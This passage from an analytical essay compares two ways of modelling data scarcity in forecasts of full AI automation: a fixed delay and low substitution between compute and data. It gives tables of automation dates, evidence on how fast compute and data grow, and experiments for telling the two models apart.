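Since Davidson finds gaps from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, the table repeats the calculation for gaps of 2 and 6 OOMs. It also includes σ = 0.7, which is close to the value that the scaling laws for text and images imply when data is scarce.

| Treatment | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data term | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Three-year delay on the last task | 7 | 11 | 15 |
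| Unlimited σ | 4.6 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| σ = 2 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| σ = 1 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| σ = 0.7 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| σ = 0.5 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| σ near 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The delay adds 3 years in every column, while a σ near 0 adds 6, 12 and 18 years. The delay adds more time than σ = 1 if the gap is 2 OOMs, about the same if it is 4, and less if it is 6.

Assuming a constant growth rate overstates the time needed to cross the narrow gap. Davidson estimates that two orders of magnitude would take only two to three years, because developers could cover about half of that by putting a larger fraction of the world's chips into one training run.

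If the requirement for full automation stays at 1e36 FLOP, the columns also start from different levels of effective compute. With a gap of 6 OOMs, AI reaches the 20% mark at 1e30 FLOP instead of 1e32, which is four years earlier if effective compute grows by half an OOM a year. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI reaches the mark at 1e34 FLOP, four years later than at 1e32. Counting every column from the year in which compute reaches 1e32 FLOP therefore changes the comparison.

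| Treatment | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data term | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Three-year delay on the last task | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| σ near 0 | 14 | 20 | 26 |

The size of the gap now matters only when data limits progress, because the example assumes that data keeps up with compute until the 20% mark and falls behind afterwards. A wider gap therefore means that data starts falling behind sooner. But in Davidson's full model, a wider gap also means that AI starts helping with research at a lower level of compute, which brings full automation forward.

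### Faster data and different weights

The assumed growth of data affects the forecast a lot if σ is low and very little if σ is high. The next table goes back to the 4-OOM gap with equal weights.

| Growth of data, OOMs a year | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 10 | 9.0 |
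| 0.4 | 10 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If data grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, the choice of σ matters little, since every date falls between years 8 and 10. At 0.1 OOMs a year, it moves the date by about 30 years.

The equal weights are also questionable. Because both inputs equal 1 in year 0, the weight on data is the percentage by which *Y* rises in that year if data rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues connect such percentages to budgets with a standard result from economics. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, and doubling all of them doubles the output, each input's share of spending equals its weight. For a company that spends 10 cents on data for every dollar of compute, the weight on data would be about 0.09.

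| Weight on data | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 20 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

With σ = 0.7, lowering the weight from 50% to 10% brings full automation forward by more than six years. Current budgets suggest a weight nearer 10%, although free web data probably makes that figure too low. The weight also depends on the budget share in year 0, which may differ from today's.

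The late dates also depend on the fixed growth rates, under which developers can't move money from chips to data as data gets scarcer. Year 18.5 is believable only if more money can't make data grow much faster.

A forecaster can also combine a delay with substitution. Suppose σ is 0.7, the weights are equal, and developers start collecting the first batch of data on the last task in year 8. They finish in year 11, but the combined input doesn't pass the threshold until year 16.5, so the delay doesn't postpone full automation. If they wait until year 16.5 to start, full automation comes in year 19.5.

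### The interval between partial and full automation

With no data term, eight years separate 20% and 100% automation. A three-year delay can lengthen this interval, shorten it or leave it alone:

- If only the last task waits, AI reaches 20% in year 0 and 100% in year 11, an interval of 11 years.
- If every task waits, AI reaches 20% in year 3 and 100% in year 11, and the interval is still eight years.
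- If only the tasks at the 20% mark wait, AI reaches 20% in year 3 and 100% in year 8, an interval of five years.

In the substitution treatment, the interval equals the date in the table because data starts to fall behind compute only in year 0. The 2-OOM column shows when AI gets halfway across a 4-OOM gap. With σ = 0.7, the first half takes 7.1 years and the second takes more than nine. With σ = 2, the first half takes 4.9 years and the second takes 4.2, because compute contributes a larger share of the growth as its lead over data widens.

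The treatments also differ in how much they predict AI can do before full automation. Suppose, for illustration, that each OOM adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. If only the last task has to wait for data, AI can do every other task in year 8. With σ = 1 it can do 76% of tasks by then, and with σ near 0 only 52%. An employer or a government would notice that difference long before anyone could check the full-automation date.

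In Farboodi and colleagues' economy, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. This would look more like a series of delays that get longer towards the end.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for the growth of compute, and it suggests that half an OOM a year is too slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year. Together these come to 1.1 to 1.7 OOMs a year. They warn that figures for training compute since 2024 are scarce, and economic output may not grow fast enough to pay for the trend indefinitely. A CES forecast should also move data's share of algorithmic progress into *D*.

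Even the lower figure of 1.1 OOMs changes the comparison a great deal.

| Treatment, with a 4-OOM gap | Compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year | Compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| No data term | 8 | 3.6 |
| Three-year delay on the last task | 11 | 6.6 |
| σ = 1, equal weights | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| σ near 0 | 20 | 20 |

A larger fraction of the forecast depends on data when compute grows faster. A three-year delay lengthens the slower forecast by 38% and the faster one by 83%.

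There is far less evidence on the growth of data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, has categories for compute, staff and other costs, but none for data. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says that Mercor's annualised revenue went from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, which is a sign of rapid growth. At that pace, it would rise eightfold in a year. But this is one vendor's revenue, which can rise because the vendor takes customers from competitors or raises prices.

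DePue's forecast that the whole market will grow from $7 billion to $100 billion a year over four years is more useful here, and implies growth of about 0.29 OOMs a year. If that money bought examples of constant quality at a constant price, and the need for data grew with the square root of compute, the largest training run the data could support would grow by nearly 0.6 OOMs a year. In the original example, data would then stay ahead of compute, and full automation would come in year 8 even with σ near 0. Data would still fall behind if compute grew by 1.1 OOMs a year.

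Environments also become less useful as models improve, which counts against such optimism. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model succeeds at about 70% of its attempts. If half of a developer's tasks become too easy every year, the developer has to build new tasks equal to 76% of its starting stock, instead of 26%, to end the year with the 26% more useful tasks that the example assumes. Nobody has published the rate at which tasks become too easy, and it presumably rises when models improve faster.

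Among the other numbers, only σ has experimental support, and only for text and images. The 4-OOM gap is a judgement. The three-year delay is a guess, and so is the assumption that compute and data are in balance in year 0. If developers started with enough data for a run ten times larger, full automation with σ near 0 would come in year 15 instead of year 20.

It is too early to treat any of the late dates as a finding. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the economists from Cunningham and colleagues' paper list data among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

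### Telling a delay from low substitution

The dates on which AI masters tasks can distinguish some of these forecasts early. By year 4 of the example, compute has grown by 2 OOMs. If data delays only the last task, AI can already do every task with a threshold in the first half of the gap. If σ is near 0, the combined input has grown by only 0.8 OOMs, and AI still can't do many of those tasks.

But dates can't rule out a delay that grows with scale, because in this example three extra years of waiting for each order of magnitude would produce the same dates as σ near 0. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that changes one input at a time.

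Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to test this for researchers and compute: ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. An AI company could ask the same question about data or, better, train models with the extra inputs and measure the gains. The table shows the expected effects on a task that AI can't yet do. The percentages are gains in the combined input, with the inputs weighted equally.

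| Change | No data on the skill yet | Data scarce, σ near 0 | Data scarce, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double compute | None | None | 41% |
| Double the data already held | None | 100% | 41% |
| Double both | None | 100% | 100% |
| Add a small first batch of data on a missing skill | Large | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Doubling compute alone therefore can't distinguish missing data from a σ near 0, because it has no effect in either case. The developer also has to try adding more of the kind of data it already has. If that doesn't help but a few hundred recordings of the missing skill do, the obstacle was a delay, and extra compute should then start to help again. If progress stops soon after each new batch of data, compute is a poor substitute for data even when the developer has some.

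One such experiment isn't enough to estimate σ, because the result also depends on the weights. The company should repeat it with compute further ahead of data. With equal weights and balanced inputs, doubling compute raises the combined input by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. When compute is already 100 times ahead of data, doubling it raises the combined input by 0.5% if σ is 0.5 and by 89% if σ is 2. A gain that shrinks as the ratio of compute to data rises suggests that σ is below 1, and a gain that grows suggests that it is above 1.

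To measure these gains, the company could compare the model's test scores with those of earlier models. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each past doubling of effective compute added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling compute with the same data still adds that much, data isn't limiting the model. The company would also need separate tests for work such as claims handling, which the index could fail to measure.

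Outsiders can watch how quickly models improve in new domains. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and programming environments came first, and that office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, is now a major area of growth. If models become good at office work soon after the first decent environments arrive, a short delay describes the problem well. If they improve only as fast as developers add environments, even while compute grows much faster, that is evidence of low substitution between compute and environments.

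Spending should also differ between the treatments. If data needs only add a delay, a company can cut its spending on a domain once it has covered that domain. If data trades off against compute with a low σ, and compute grows faster than data, the company has a reason to keep increasing its spending on data in every domain, including programming, where it already has the most data.
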